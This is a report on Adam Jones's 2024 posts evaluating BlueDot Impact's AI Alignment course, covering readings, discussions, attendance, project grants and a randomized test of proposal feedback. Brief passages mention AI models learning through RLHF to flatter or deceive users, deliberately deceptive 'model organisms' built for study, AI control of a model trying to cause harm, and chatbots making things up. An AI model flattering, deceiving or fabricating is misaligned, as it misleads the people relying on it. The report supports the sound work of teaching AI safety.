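# Adam Jones's BlueDot Impact posts on redesigning and evaluating AI safety courses

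## The courses and the posts about them

BlueDot Impact is a non-profit organisation that runs free, part-time online courses on AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. One of them, the AI Alignment course, introduces people to technical research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Adam Jones ran that course in 2024, and during the year he published a series of posts on how it had gone, what he changed and whether the changes worked. He and his colleagues collected most of the figures themselves, in two rounds that began in March and June 2024. (A round is one run of the course from start to finish.)

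### From a reading group to BlueDot

The course grew out of an AI safety reading group in Cambridge, England. The reading group was run by EA Cambridge, a local group in the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good. Late in 2020, the organisers could see that it was not working well. People came with very uneven knowledge, so keen newcomers got lost and left, and the regulars learned little. The researcher Richard Ngo offered to put together a proper curriculum. Ten organisers of AI safety groups tried it out between January and March 2021, and that summer EA Cambridge ran it online for people around the world. The organisers had expected about 50 applications and got more than 250. They accepted 168 participants and found 28 facilitators to lead the discussions.

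That summer programme already had the structure that Jones later worked with: some introductory machine learning, seven weeks of reading with a weekly discussion in groups of about five, and an optional final project. Its organisers founded BlueDot in August 2022 to work only on the courses, and ran the AI courses under the name AI Safety Fundamentals.

According to BlueDot Impact's *Who we are*, at the start of 2023 the curriculum was on a static web page, staff took five to ten minutes to move one participant to another group, and nobody kept reliable attendance records. By the end of that year, BlueDot had redesigned the alignment course and built its own software, including a video-call system that logs attendance. The 2024 attendance figures therefore come from a log, but for the previous alignment round, in early 2023, Jones (2024) could give only a best estimate in *Curriculum development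 retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*. Any comparison of attendance between the two years depends on that estimate.

BlueDot Impact gives Jones's title as Technical AI Specialist, but his job was broader than that suggests. In a team of five, he chose readings and wrote some of them, drafted exercises, interviewed participants, analysed the advertising and helped decide who got a place.

### One round, from application to certificate

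*Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) follows participants through the whole round, starting with an application form built around three open questions. BlueDot interviewed applicants and found that many had been guessing what it was looking for, and that some found the guideline of four sentences per answer too restrictive. It added guidance and raised the guideline to seven sentences. An AI system scored the applications against written criteria, but a person made every decision, which took several days because there were more than a thousand applications. Applications closed on 7 February, and BlueDot sent every decision by 16 February, the date it had published.

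The course was free. BlueDot had considered charging a fee, partly to depend less on grants and partly to see whether people valued the course enough to pay. But the highest prices interviewees would accept ranged from $85 to $2,000, and several very promising candidates said a fee would keep them out. Civil servants and students were especially likely to say so.

Accepted applicants confirmed their place by entering the hours they were free each week. A scheduling program then sorted them into cohorts by availability and experience. BlueDot Impact describes a cohort as a group of five to eight participants who meet online with a facilitator, usually once a week.

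The first meeting was an icebreaker of about 80 minutes. BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* schedules it almost to the minute, with introductions, four rounds of six-minute conversations in pairs, a discussion of how the course works and what norms the group wants to follow, and an exercise in which people write down what "wild success" would look like for them. 93% of the participants who had confirmed a place attended.

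Then came the learning phase, seven weeks of reading and discussion. Each week participants spent two to three hours on the set readings and videos and on written exercises, all of which they found on a website called the course hub. They then met for an hour and 50 minutes. The sessions went through, in order:

- the near future of AI
- the arguments for worrying about its safety
- reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers
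- scalable oversight, or ways to supervise AI on tasks that people struggle to check
- mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model
- technical approaches to governance
- ways to contribute to the field

The discussions were much more scripted than a university seminar. In the first one, participants spent 15 minutes on questions left over from the readings. They spent the next half-hour on cases of software failure that they had looked up beforehand, first writing alone, then talking in pairs, then as a group. After a break, they did a role-play in which a secretive company was about to release an AI that could do many remote jobs. The cohort were the only outsiders who knew, and they had 24 hours to act. Partway through, the facilitator announced that North Korea had stolen the model. At the end, everyone wrote down what they had learned and what had gone badly.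 BlueDot revised the session plans so often that it told facilitators to wait until just before each session to copy the plan.

People who could not make a session could join another cohort for that week. They asked to switch 1,052 times in the March round, and staff had to handle 15% of those requests by hand. BlueDot also tried to automatically remove people who missed two sessions in a row, but a bug caused the software to remove some participants it should have kept.

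In the last weeks, the project phase, each participant worked on an independent project related to AI safety, such as an experiment, an explainer, a piece of theory or a policy proposal. For this phase, BlueDot put participants into new cohorts, which met four times to set goals and comment on one another's work. BlueDot's judges then graded each submission as low, moderate or high quality and chose some for prizes.

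Participants could earn a certificate either by attending almost all of the learning phase or by attending most of it and submitting a project of at least moderate quality. A certificate from the March round therefore does not prove that its holder finished a project. Jones admits that BlueDot decided on this rule late and could have told participants sooner, when it might still have motivated them.

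The June round kept the same outline, but BlueDot Impact dropped a confusing preliminary week on machine learning, added an eighth learning session and left people in their original cohorts for the projects.

### What Jones published, and when

BlueDot Impact's *Blog* lists fourteen posts that Jones wrote or co-wrote between April and October 2024. Some are small and practical, such as one on sound quality in the discussions (9 April) and one on grants for projects (26 April). The main piece is the review of the March round, which he published in three parts on 2 July. One part covers the curriculum and another covers systems. In the third, *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (2024), Jones asks how well BlueDot picks its participants. The June round had started two weeks before the review came out, and BlueDot's summary of its changes for June dates from about the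 same time as the review.

Three posts on advertising followed on 7 August. On 13 September Jones summarised his interviews with participants in the June round, and on 16 September he proposed breaking the courses up into modules. He published a test of whether feedback on project proposals leads to better projects on 21 October. He reviewed the whole June round in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (2024), published on 30 October.

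The last post is a guide to what the course leaves out. Jones published it on 12 December 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Not Covered*. In it, BlueDot Impact gives participants in the October 2024 round a paragraph or two on each of several research areas, including agent foundations (theoretical work on how powerful AI agents might behave) and cooperative AI (the study of what happens when many AI systems interact). BlueDot Impact had offered the June participants a nearly identical page.

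All of these posts date from 2024. The courses of 2023 come into them mainly as a baseline.

### Working in public

On 16 June 2024, Jones explained why BlueDot was putting so much of its work online. BlueDot called the policy "working in public" and described it as a trial, modelled on companies such as the software firm GitLab. One reason was that people new to a field are less likely to email a stranger for a document, so even a small obstacle, like having to ask, turns many people away. BlueDot also expected to benefit itself, because published answers would save staff from handling the same requests repeatedly, and good material would raise its standing and help it hire. Over the preceding weeks, it had released its session plans, its guidance and training course for facilitators, and the source code of its software.

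The March review was part of this policy, but Jones wrote it primarily as a working document. He addresses the curriculum part mainly to himself, and the other two parts to himself and his colleague Li-Lian Ang. BlueDot Impact says the review might also be useful to prospective applicants, prospective staff, people who run their own versions of the course, and possible funders.

Jones is often blunt, as someone writing notes for himself has good reason to be. He calls the first opening event of the March round "poor-quality" and reports that paid advertising brought in no participants he counted as strong. But applicants and funders were also reading, and the posts include many glowing testimonials and several notices that BlueDot is hiring. The admissions of failure are probably the most reliable part of the record, since Jones had nothing to gain by inventing them. The praise deserves more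 caution. BlueDot sent its feedback survey to everyone it had accepted, including dropouts, but none of the dropouts Jones contacted for the September interviews replied.

### What counted as improvement

In the June review, Jones says BlueDot's aim is for more people with the right motivation, skills and context to have a positive impact on the world's most important problems. He did not try to measure that impact directly, for good reasons. BlueDot would have to know whether its graduates were doing any good, and how much of that good was due to the course. Even with perfect information on both, the answer would come slowly, because many graduates need further training before they can contribute much. A new round of the course started every few months, so Jones had to decide what to change long before he could have that answer.

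So he used proxies, things that are easy to measure and that he assumed would move in the same direction as the aim. Each came with a condition, stated or implied by his phrase "all else held equal":

| Part of the course | What Jones counted as better | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | More accepted participants | The standard for acceptance |
| Readings | Higher ratings from participants | The learning objectives still get met |
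| Learning phase | Higher attendance, and a better grasp of the material by participants' own account | Everything else |
| Project phase | More projects, and better ones | Everything else |

Jones insists on the learning objectives as a condition because ratings could otherwise rise simply because someone took out the hard readings. The number of accepted participants may be a poor measure of marketing, since BlueDot could usually offer only as many places as it had facilitators for. A larger intake may instead reflect a good month for recruiting facilitators. Attendance also tends to fall week by week, so the June round, which had one more learning session than the March round, would be expected to have lower attendance at its last session.

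Jones points out that attendance is a poor guide to engagement in the project phase, because some participants preferred to meet their facilitator one-to-one and others skipped sessions to work on their projects. He identified strong participants partly by their projects, but he calls his criteria "highly lossy proxies for impact" and gives examples of people they miss. One participant, who worked in national security, did an interesting-sounding project but could not share it, so BlueDot could not evaluate it fully. A couple of others, some already in senior posts in governments or think tanks, skipped the project to do similar work.

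The proxies seem reasonable for the decisions Jones faced. If participants dislike being moved to a new cohort and stop coming, attendance will probably show it, and BlueDot can stop moving them. But even a rise in all the proxies would not show whether the course puts more people into useful work. Jones knew this, and he mentions an internal project, "operation priority paths", meant to get closer to measuring the real aim. His colleague Dewi Erwan had also published a follow-up in May 2024 on the careers of people who took the course in 2022.

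Jones has since left BlueDot and now works on safety at the AI company Anthropic. By 2026 BlueDot had a staff of 20 and had raised $71 million. It had trained more than 10,000 people, according to its *About us* page.

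## Readings, weekly discussions and facilitators

Jones made two large changes to the weekly teaching after the March 2024 round, removing an introductory week and adding a session. BlueDot Impact explained at the start of the June round that feedback had been too good to justify more drastic changes.

The introductory week, "week 0", covered the basics of machine learning. It had readings and exercises but no discussion, and it fell in the same week as the icebreaker, so participants mixed the two up. It also set a bad precedent, because every later discussion was about that week's reading. For June, Jones moved the essential material into week 1 and some of week 1's material into week 2. He made a few readings optional after realising that people could follow the rest of the course without them.

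The new session covered three research areas:

- adversarial robustness, or making a model behave well even when someone designs inputs to make it fail
- machine unlearning, or removing dangerous knowledge from a model that has already learned it
- AI control, or getting useful work out of a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm

In March, control had been part of the governance week, where it was a little out of place and took time from a crowded subject. Robustness and unlearning had been missing, and participants had expressed interest in them. Another reason for the change was that most BlueDot courses had eight learning sessions and this one had seven.

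Every reading in the new session averaged above 4 out of 5. But participants found control less relevant than the rest, and Jones considered dropping it. Later sessions did not build on it, good readings were scarce, and he thought people could learn it later fairly easily.

### What participants read

Participants could rate each reading or video on the course hub. In the March round, the core resources, which everyone was supposed to read, averaged 4.35 out of 5 across 6,118 ratings. Videos did best, at 4.5. The average for everything, including optional items, was 4.27 across 8,400 ratings, which implies a little over 4 for the optional items alone. An optional item rarely had more than 20 readers, so Jones concluded that BlueDot should spend most of its effort on the core list. But he noted that those 20 might be the keenest participants, and that others might have read the items without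 ticking them off.

The average rating was above 4 for 91% of core resources. The lowest rated, at 3.7 each, were an article about the chip maker Nvidia and an introduction to mechanistic interpretability. Jones removed the Nvidia article and publicly asked for better introductions to interpretability. He had found no excellent introduction to interpretability, scalable oversight or technical governance, so BlueDot wrote some of its own material, which participants often named as the best on the course.

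Most of the very low ratings came from people who found a resource too easy or too hard, in about equal numbers. Jones took this to mean that the level was about right and that he did not need to split the course by technical skill. The even split is weak evidence for that, because a course pitched between two audiences and suiting neither could produce the same result. Jones also noted that there were very few such ratings, which is stronger evidence.

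In June, the session on mechanistic interpretability had the highest ratings but also drew the most complaints in the end-of-course feedback. Several people said the readings were very tricky, and more than one suggested spreading them over two sessions. These results are compatible, because people can value a reading they struggled with, and some of those who struggled most had probably left by the sixth session. If Jones had looked only at ratings, his chosen proxy for the quality of the readings, he would have left this session unchanged.

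In the end-of-course survey for March, participants said what they had found most valuable and what "wasn't great". Of the responses, 63% praised the readings and exercises, 50% the group discussions, 24% contact with other participants and 20% the facilitators. The most common complaint, at 16%, was about the course hub, which was slow and lost people's answers to exercises. Another 6% wanted more technical content, and 3% found the course too intense or the reading times too optimistic. The percentages count only what people thought to mention, so those who didn't praise their facilitator were not necessarily unhappy with them. Jones does not say how many people responded.

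Because of the lost answers, many participants stopped trusting the hub and kept their work in private files, where Jones could not read it to check whether the exercises were clear. Comprehension questions, which participants could mark themselves, worked better. He drafted them with AI tools. About half of the suggestions were irrelevant or vague and about 30% were wrong, but he could easily generate many and keep the good fifth. In June he added a set to every learning session.

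### How the discussions worked

Participants in both rounds named an activity called teach-swap-explain among their favourites. In the March session plans, BlueDot Impact uses it to teach people about misalignment, where an AI system does something its designers did not intend:

1. Before the session, each participant researches one case.
2. At the session, everyone enters their case in a shared table and pairs up with someone who studied a different one.
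3. For seven minutes, one partner teaches their case without looking at their notes. The other asks questions until they could explain from memory what the system was supposed to do, what it did and why.
4. The partners swap roles for another seven minutes.
5. The group comes back together for about 20 minutes. Two to four people explain the case they have just learned, and the person who taught it to them says whether they got it right. The group then briefly discusses each case.

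The no-notes rule relies on the testing effect, the finding that people remember material better after having to recall it. BlueDot used the same steps for scalable oversight methods and for policy interventions.

Participants said the activity made them do the exercise properly because a partner was relying on them, and that they liked researching something of their own. The activity works badly when people come unprepared. One person BlueDot interviewed disliked it because others had sometimes barely looked at their case or had chosen the same one.

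In the agree/disagree votes, participants spent five minutes marking their gut reactions to statements such as "Good AIs will protect us from bad AIs". They then spent ten minutes in pairs, looking for the beliefs that led them to vote differently, before a discussion with the whole cohort. In the governance session, they voted on policies, including a ban on American companies training models 100 times larger than GPT-4.

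The votes depend on participants disagreeing, and at first they disagreed too little. Jones learned this from the lead cohorts, which met before the others each week so that BlueDot could adjust the plan. He tried different statements during the week, but still thought they could be more controversial.

Jones also found that in open discussions, asking how to improve a proposal was generally more productive than asking why it might fail or whether it was any good. He did not test this formally or explain it. One plausible reason is that people asked to improve a proposal have to find a weakness and then try to fix it, while people asked only to criticize it can stop at the first flaw.

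In the session on scalable oversight, for example, participants discussed debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other and a human judges who is right. They listed ways to extend it, such as letting the judge ask questions. Then, in pairs, they picked the most promising ideas, worked out how to test them and asked what might make them fail. The session plan still left plenty of room for criticism, but of ideas the participants had come up with themselves.

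Some other popular activities used real models. After learning about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), participants picked one of its known problems, such as a chatbot repeating its user's opinions back to them, and tried to reproduce it in a live chatbot. A couple of people in June found the session plans repetitive. Jones kept the formats because he thought they taught the concepts well and the complaint was rare.

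### What good facilitators did

In its advert for facilitators on the AI Safety Fundamentals site, BlueDot asked for familiarity with the curriculum and past work in a relevant area, such as machine learning research or public policy. It did not expect facilitators to design lessons. They got two weeks of training in running discussions, rather than in AI safety. The work took around five hours a week and paid £1,180 per cohort for a whole course.

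Many of the facilitator habits that participants in the June round praised in interviews with BlueDot Impact were simple. Good facilitators gave people time to think before anyone spoke. They summarised what someone had said, which made the speaker feel heard and helped everyone else follow. They directed questions to people who had been quiet for a while. They also let a good discussion run over a little and cut a poor one short. The March review had encouraged facilitators to do this by describing the timings as guidelines.

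Breakout rooms, where people talk in pairs, kept participants busy for more of the session and helped them get to know each other. The amount of breakout time people wanted depended partly on cohort size. In March, members of large cohorts wanted more of it, while members of small ones wanted more discussion as a whole group.

Pairs worked less well on very technical material, because sometimes neither person knew the answer. BlueDot had anticipated this, and in its plans for the RLHF and interpretability sessions it warns facilitators that the material confuses people. It tells them to drop into the rooms to help, and to put people in threes if necessary. This only works if the facilitator knows the subject. Facilitators who could suggest a relevant paper on the spot impressed participants, and some participants said the facilitator was the most useful person to ask when the rest of the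 cohort was also confused.

A later BlueDot Impact guide for new facilitators gives much of the same advice. Its author, who runs biosecurity groups, changes the timers when a discussion is going well, visits breakout rooms on mute and sometimes gives priority to people who have not yet spoken. Participants divide up the next week's options at the end of each session so that they do not all prepare the same one, which is the main weakness of teach-swap-explain. The author used to let unprepared people sit in silently, but found that this disrupted the session and that they often came unprepared again, so they now have to reschedule.

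All of this is evidence about what participants liked. BlueDot did not compare how much people learned under different facilitators, and a lively cohort can make its facilitator seem more skilled.

### What participants remembered

Jones held the interviews over a week in September 2024 to follow up on feedback about the discussions. He chose people with a range of technical backgrounds. Everyone he spoke to had completed the learning phase, because none of the dropouts he invited replied.

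Almost all the interviewees said they did every required reading, which is unsurprising because they were still on the course in week 10. Jones points out this bias. The interviews are a better guide to how committed participants studied. Most interviewees asked AI models to explain difficult papers, for example, and some found out only in the discussion that the model had made things up.

Jones also asked the interviewees to explain RLHF, which they had studied about eight weeks earlier. He was looking for roughly this answer:

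1. People compare different responses to the same prompt.
2. After many comparisons, each response gets a score, calculated with the Elo system that also ranks chess players.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these scores.
4. The original model is trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for changing too much.

Most people gave an accurate but vague version. They knew that a model trained on internet text produces responses, that people judge them, and that the model then produces more of what people like. They also knew what can go wrong: people often prefer answers that flatter them or merely look right, so the model can learn to flatter or deceive. Few could explain how the judgements get into the model. Some mentioned Elo scores, the reward model or the reinforcement learning step. (Leaving out Elo is no great mistake,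 since developers often train the reward model directly on the comparisons.)

For many graduates, a vague understanding of RLHF is probably enough. One interviewee, a policy analyst, needed to follow a fast-moving field full of misinformation, and knowing that RLHF rewards answers people like helps with that. Someone who wants to do research on RLHF needs the missing steps. The check also has no baseline, because Jones did not test what people knew before the course, and some may have already known the outline.

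In his review of the June round, Jones judged that participants picked up knowledge "very well", but that the course did only an "okay, but not excellent" job on motivation and skills. The recall check supports what he says about knowledge if knowledge means the gist of each technique, as he puts it. He also relied on exercises, projects and what facilitators told him.

His lower marks for skills seem fair. By skills he meant critical thinking, clear writing and research taste (the ability to tell good research ideas from bad ones). Hiring managers had told BlueDot that applicants often lacked these, but he admits that the course had not taught them deliberately enough. He thought research taste had improved since March, though for most people only from "poor" to "okay". When participants fell short on motivation, they commonly did not grasp how much catastrophic risks matter, or misunderstood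 which parts of AI safety BlueDot wanted them to work on.

### Did the extra week lower attendance?

In July 2024, Jones reported that 74% of participants had attended the last learning session of the March round. His October review gives the March figure as 71% and does not explain the change. In the June round, 67% attended the last session.

Any of these figures is high. Jones compares the March round with eight-week online courses, which 2% to 15% of people usually complete, but most of those courses don't select their students or give them a small group that expects them each week. BlueDot's October 2023 pandemics course is a fairer comparison. It had reliable attendance records, and 62% came to its last learning session.

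Jones thinks attendance probably fell in June because of the added session. His own figures only partly support this. In March, attendance fell from 75% to 74% between the last two learning sessions, and in July he cited that drop as evidence that having one session fewer made little difference. By the same reasoning, an extra session should have lowered June's attendance by about one point. The actual gap was four points, or seven if the original March figure is right.

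The extra week explains more of the gap if attendance fell at its average weekly rate. In March, attendance fell from 93% at the icebreaker to a little over 70% seven sessions later, or about three points a week. At that rate, an extra week accounts for most of a four-point gap but less than half of a seven-point one. To settle the question, Jones would have to compare attendance at the seventh session in both rounds, which should be about equal if the extra week caused the gap. The gap may also be due to chance, which would often produce a four-point difference even with 300 participants in each round.

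Jones was unsure. Elsewhere in the October review, he says it is plausible that June did better, since people stayed an extra week.

Participants made 1,052 requests to switch cohort in March. This probably kept attendance up, because someone who was busy on Tuesday could come on Thursday. But switching also disrupted the cohorts. One March participant said theirs had only two or three regulars, and some of the June interviewees felt less connected to the groups they switched into and were more hesitant to speak. When cohorts became too small, BlueDot disbanded them, in one case without giving the facilitator much warning.

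Automatically removing people who missed two sessions in a row should have made cohorts more reliable. Jones looked for a fall in absences and found no clear pattern. The software had removed some people by mistake and may have missed others it should have removed, so the March round cannot show whether the policy works.

### What the course left out

Some facilitators of the June round thought the course did not make its focus on catastrophic risks clear enough. Jones agreed and mainly blamed session 2, "What is AI alignment?", the only session whose readings averaged 4 or below. He planned significant changes to it for October. He also reports, without responding to it, one facilitator's suggestion that the techniques on the course do not help people address the fundamental problems of alignment at all.

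Some interviewees said the course spent too much time on near-term risks and could give people the wrong impression of how much AI might change. An equal number said it spent too much on long-term risks, which sounded to them like science fiction. The right balance depends on the course's purpose, so the even split doesn't show that BlueDot had found it. BlueDot wanted people to understand catastrophic risks and work on reducing them. Some participants still found those risks far-fetched after finishing the course, which was a reason to explain them better, and Jones set out to do so.

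Agent foundations is the most notable omission. It was the eighth session in BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)*, but *AI Alignment*, the version with the added session on robustness, has no session on it. In its guide to omitted topics for the October 2024 round, BlueDot Impact says only that an eight-week, part-time course cannot cover everything. Yet it also gives good reasons there for including the subject, noting that future AI may not resemble the neural networks that most of the course is about and that researchers have not even agreed on a definition of alignment.

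The main argument against including a week of abstract mathematics and philosophy is that it would be hard for beginners, many of whom already struggled with interpretability. One interviewee asked for a week on agent foundations and singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn, but some others wanted less theory and more empirical work. For an introductory course, a short description with links seems a reasonable compromise, though it probably reaches few people because participants rarely read anything optional.

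The guide is equally brief on developmental interpretability, which studies how a model's structure changes during training, and shard theory, which explains a model's behaviour as the result of many small drives that are active in different situations. It also covers "model organisms" of misalignment, which are deceptive models that researchers build so they can study them.

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* describes the organization's current technical course, which takes 30 hours over either six days or six weeks. BlueDot promises that an AI safety expert will lead every discussion. Newcomers can get background from a separate two-hour course, as they once did from week 0. The outline in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* lists units on training safer models, testing them for danger, interpretability and limiting harm, but none on agent foundations. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5* now has readings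 dedicated to catastrophic risks, including AI-enabled coups, pandemics and the collapse of critical infrastructure. The unit also covers AI control, which Jones had thought of scrapping.

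## Independent projects and the plan to split the courses

In the March 2024 round, attendance fell from 74% at the last learning session to 54% at the first project session. The course lost about as many people in that one step as in the whole learning phase. By the final project session, attendance had fallen to 39%, and 36% of participants submitted a project.

BlueDot had moved everyone into a new cohort between the two phases. Jones (2024) explained to participants that April, in *How to do an excellent AI alignment project*, that the new groups would bring together people with similar projects. BlueDot hoped they would understand one another's subjects well enough to help. But participants also got a new meeting time and a group of strangers. One facilitator said that the old cohorts "had built a bond between participants" and that the new ones were much less engaged. Jones concluded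 that the reshuffle was a mistake.

Other factors probably contributed too. Some people take a course for the readings and discussions and never mean to do a project, and BlueDot had not made clear on its course pages how much time the projects would take. Facilitators also thought many of the suggested ideas were too ambitious for newcomers. The pandemics course had a similar proportional loss, from 62% at the last learning session to 35% at the last project session.

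### What changed for June

For the June round, BlueDot left the cohorts alone. It had already done so on its AI governance course that spring, where early figures suggested that more people carried on to the projects. Jones also gave participants more structure:

- a proposal template, so that people had somewhere to start
- check-ins at which they set goals for the week
- firmer requirements for commenting on one another's work
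- a template for the write-up
- examples of strong projects from the March round

Participants had asked for examples more than anything else. BlueDot had no alignment projects to show them in March, because the only earlier projects, from its first attempt in 2023, were closer to career planning than to research. It had since decided that people should do actual research, because skills practised on one kind of task often don't carry over to another. It also thought most March participants could have explained more clearly what their projects had achieved, so it added the write-up template.

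When BlueDot kept cohorts together in June, some participants found their peers' feedback unhelpful because the others worked in different areas and lacked the expertise. BlueDot had hoped to avoid this problem by reshuffling cohorts in March. But many participants said the main benefit of the sessions was accountability, which doesn't require peers to understand each other's work.

### Grants for project costs

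In late April 2024, as the March participants began their projects, BlueDot started offering small grants for costs such as computing time, software and access to papers. According to BlueDot Impact's *Rapid grants for BlueDot projects*, most participants could apply in under 15 minutes. After BlueDot approved a cost, participants paid it themselves and claimed the money back. BlueDot would not usually pay for their time or for a new laptop.

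The median grant was £200. Jones reports that BlueDot approved 93% of applications, took an average of 7.2 hours to decide, and expected the scheme to cost about £2,250, including staff time. Two funded projects won prizes.

Most applicants told BlueDot that without a grant they would drop their project or do a much worse one. They had an obvious reason to say so, since BlueDot had announced that the grants were for people who could not otherwise afford their project. A participant who never applied is a more convincing case. This person wanted to run some open-source models and thought it might cost thousands of pounds. Because the scheme existed, they worked out the actual cost, about £10, and paid it themselves.

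The grants later expanded beyond the courses. After making 77 grants, worth over $50,000 in total, BlueDot Impact raised the maximum grant to $10,000 and officially began to fund other work, such as events. According to its *Grants*, BlueDot Impact has now awarded $4.3 million in 1,359 rapid grants of up to $20,000, and applicants no longer need to have taken a course.

### More projects and higher grades

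More people finished projects in June, and the judges gave them better grades:

| Round | Participants who submitted a project | High-quality share of submissions | Participants with a high-quality project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 17% | not reported | not reported |
| March 2024 | 36% | 42% | 15% |
| June 2024 | 50% | 56% | 28% |

The last column is the product of the two before it (42% of 36% is about 15%, and 56% of 50% is 28%). Jones says a project had to be novel, well communicated, useful to others and directly relevant to AI safety to count as high-quality.

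The rise in submissions is unlikely to be luck. Even with only 150 participants in each round, chance would rarely produce a 14-point gap. (The true gap may be slightly smaller, because some March projects were still arriving when Jones counted them.)

The cause of the rise is much harder to identify. The June participants stayed in their cohorts, used templates, saw examples and set weekly goals, all in the same round. They had also applied through a revised form. They may have had more time too, since BlueDot describes the June projects as lasting five weeks and the March ones four. Jones thought the changes to the project phase might explain why more people kept attending, but he was unsure which changes mattered.

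The March and June grades also may not be comparable, because the judges changed. June was the first round for which BlueDot formally hired judges. Before that, it relied on its staff, its contacts and some of its facilitators. BlueDot had applicants judge a sample project before hiring them, and the judges scored projects against a rubric. But grading still involves judgement, and a slightly more generous panel would have rated more projects as high-quality even if the work was no better. BlueDot could have checked this by having the new judges grade some March projects.

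If the new judges account for the entire rise from 42% to 56%, the share of participants with a high-quality project rose from 15% to 21%, not 28%. That would still be a clear gain, and it depends only on counting submissions.

### The test of proposal feedback

BlueDot did test one change separately. Participants in the June round submitted proposals at the start of the project phase, and the central team wanted to comment on them. It had time for only about half and did not know whether its comments were worth the effort, so it chose at random which ones to comment on.

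BlueDot Impact used randomly generated database IDs to choose which proposals received before 29 August 2024 would get comments. The team commented on 41 of them and not on the other 40. It excluded one additional proposal because it had already given that participant feedback on request.

The comments covered details of each plan and ways to narrow the project and make it more novel or useful. Participants in both groups still got feedback from their cohorts and facilitators, so the test measured only what the central team's comments added to that feedback.

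Judges later scored the finished projects from 1 to 5 on communication, relevance and research quality. Research quality counted twice, so the maximum total was 20.

| Outcome | With comments | Without comments |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted a project | 78% | 85% |
| High-quality projects | 49% | 60% |
| Communication | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Relevance | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Research quality | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Total score | 12.5 | 12.7 |

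None of these differences was statistically significant. Jones concluded that the feedback "didn't improve the quantity or quality of projects submitted", and that BlueDot should stop giving it or substantially change its approach.

Jones gives no margins of error, but the percentages are enough to work them out. They correspond to 32 submissions from 41 proposals and 34 from 40. The standard error of the difference is

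√(0.78 × 0.22 / 41 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 40) ≈ 0.086,

or 8.6 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 times that far on either side of the observed difference of −7 points, so it runs from about −24 to +10. The comments may have put off almost a quarter of the people who received them, or got another tenth of them to finish.

If 49% and 60% are shares of all proposals, the same method gives an interval of about −33 to +10 percentage points for high-quality projects. BlueDot describes them as shares of submitted projects, but no whole number out of the 32 submitted projects with comments gives 49%. Shares of all proposals fit, since 20 out of 41 rounds to 49% and 24 out of 40 is exactly 60%. If those counts are right, 63% of the submitted projects with comments were high-quality, against 71% of those without, and part of the gap in the table comes from people who never submitted a project.

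So the data don't support a claim as strong as "didn't improve". BlueDot found no sign of a benefit, but could easily have missed a modest one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of high-quality projects, it would need about 350 proposals in each group, which would take about three years at about 80 proposals a round and three rounds a year. With 40 in each group, BlueDot had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if comments raised the share from 60% to about 87%.

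It was still reasonable to stop commenting on proposals. The comments took a lot of staff time, and the group that received them did better only on communication. Jones also had good reason to rule out staff feedback as the explanation for why the project phase went better in June. Only half of these proposals got comments, so even a ten-point benefit would have raised submissions across the two groups by about five points.

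Jones suggests three reasons why the comments might not have helped, none of which he had checked:

- Participants already got good feedback from their cohorts and facilitators.
- The comments were mostly about ideas, while beginners' projects depend heavily on execution, such as making the time and having the right skills.
- Criticism at the start may have disheartened people, who then put less energy into their projects.

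Difficulty with execution seems the most likely of these explanations. June participants often got stuck on implementation and wanted help with research engineering, and some thought 20 hours was too little for a substantial project. Jones had also seen some people in earlier rounds spend most of the project phase planning. Suggestions for making a project more novel don't solve any of these problems and may make the project harder. The explanation that participants already had all the feedback they needed is less convincing, because some complained that their peers lacked expertise and that the sessions left too little time for comments. Either discouragement or chance would explain the lower submission rate.

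### The proposal to split the courses

In September 2024, while the June participants were working on their projects, Jones published his proposal to take the courses apart. The alignment and governance courses each consisted of about four weeks of introduction, four weeks of core material and five weeks of projects. BlueDot Impact considered replacing them with:

- an introduction to transformative AI (AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did), with five self-paced sessions, automatically graded assignments and no application process
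- four-week core courses on subjects such as alignment and governance
- a separate project course, which people could skip or take more than once

Jones had the idea while designing a course on AI regulation, when he realised he was redoing the same introductory sessions yet again. Almost two-thirds of the alignment and governance courses also overlapped, and some participants who took both complained of boredom.

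Jones also thought BlueDot was losing people before they started. They might wait three months for the next round and lose enthusiasm in the meantime. Only about half of those who reached the application form from a LinkedIn advert completed it. Others who had run BlueDot's courses had found that one long course attracted fewer people than two shorter ones. An illness or a busy month at work is also more likely to interrupt a longer course.

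The case for separating the projects was weaker, and Jones called parts of it "highly speculative". He knew a couple of people who already worked in AI safety and had not applied because they didn't want to do a project. He expected those who chose a separate project course to be more committed. BlueDot could also offer formats to suit different people, such as a hackathon or an intensive writing week.

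The main risk of the split for projects was that fewer people would go on to do one. Jones said BlueDot would need to test this, and the March round gives some reason to worry. Participants in that round only had to turn up to the next session with a new group, and many did not. In June, BlueDot made the move from learning to projects as smooth as it could, and more people finished. With a separate course, there would again be a break between learning and projects, and people would have to sign up again.

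Jones notes that BlueDot received more and better submissions after it once made projects "more" mandatory, but he admits it changed "a huge number of other things" at the same time. A high completion rate on a separate project course would not settle the question either, because only keen people would enrol. BlueDot would have to measure what share of people who start a core course eventually finish a project, and compare that with the 50% in June.

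Jones also worried that participants in an introduction open to everyone could easily cheat on the assignments, and that a BlueDot certificate might come to mean less. The software would have to handle perhaps ten times as many students.

### Shorter courses from December 2024

Jones stressed that this was a proposal and not a plan. In the next round, which began in October 2024, BlueDot Impact kept the projects in the alignment course and had participants meet weekly with their cohorts.

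The introductory course came first. BlueDot Impact's *Launching a 5-day Intro to Transformative AI course* advertised it as an online course for 2–6 December 2024. It had nearly the title Jones had suggested, but he had wanted a self-paced course without facilitators, so that it could take far more people. Instead, participants attended for three hours a day and had expert-led discussions in small cohorts.

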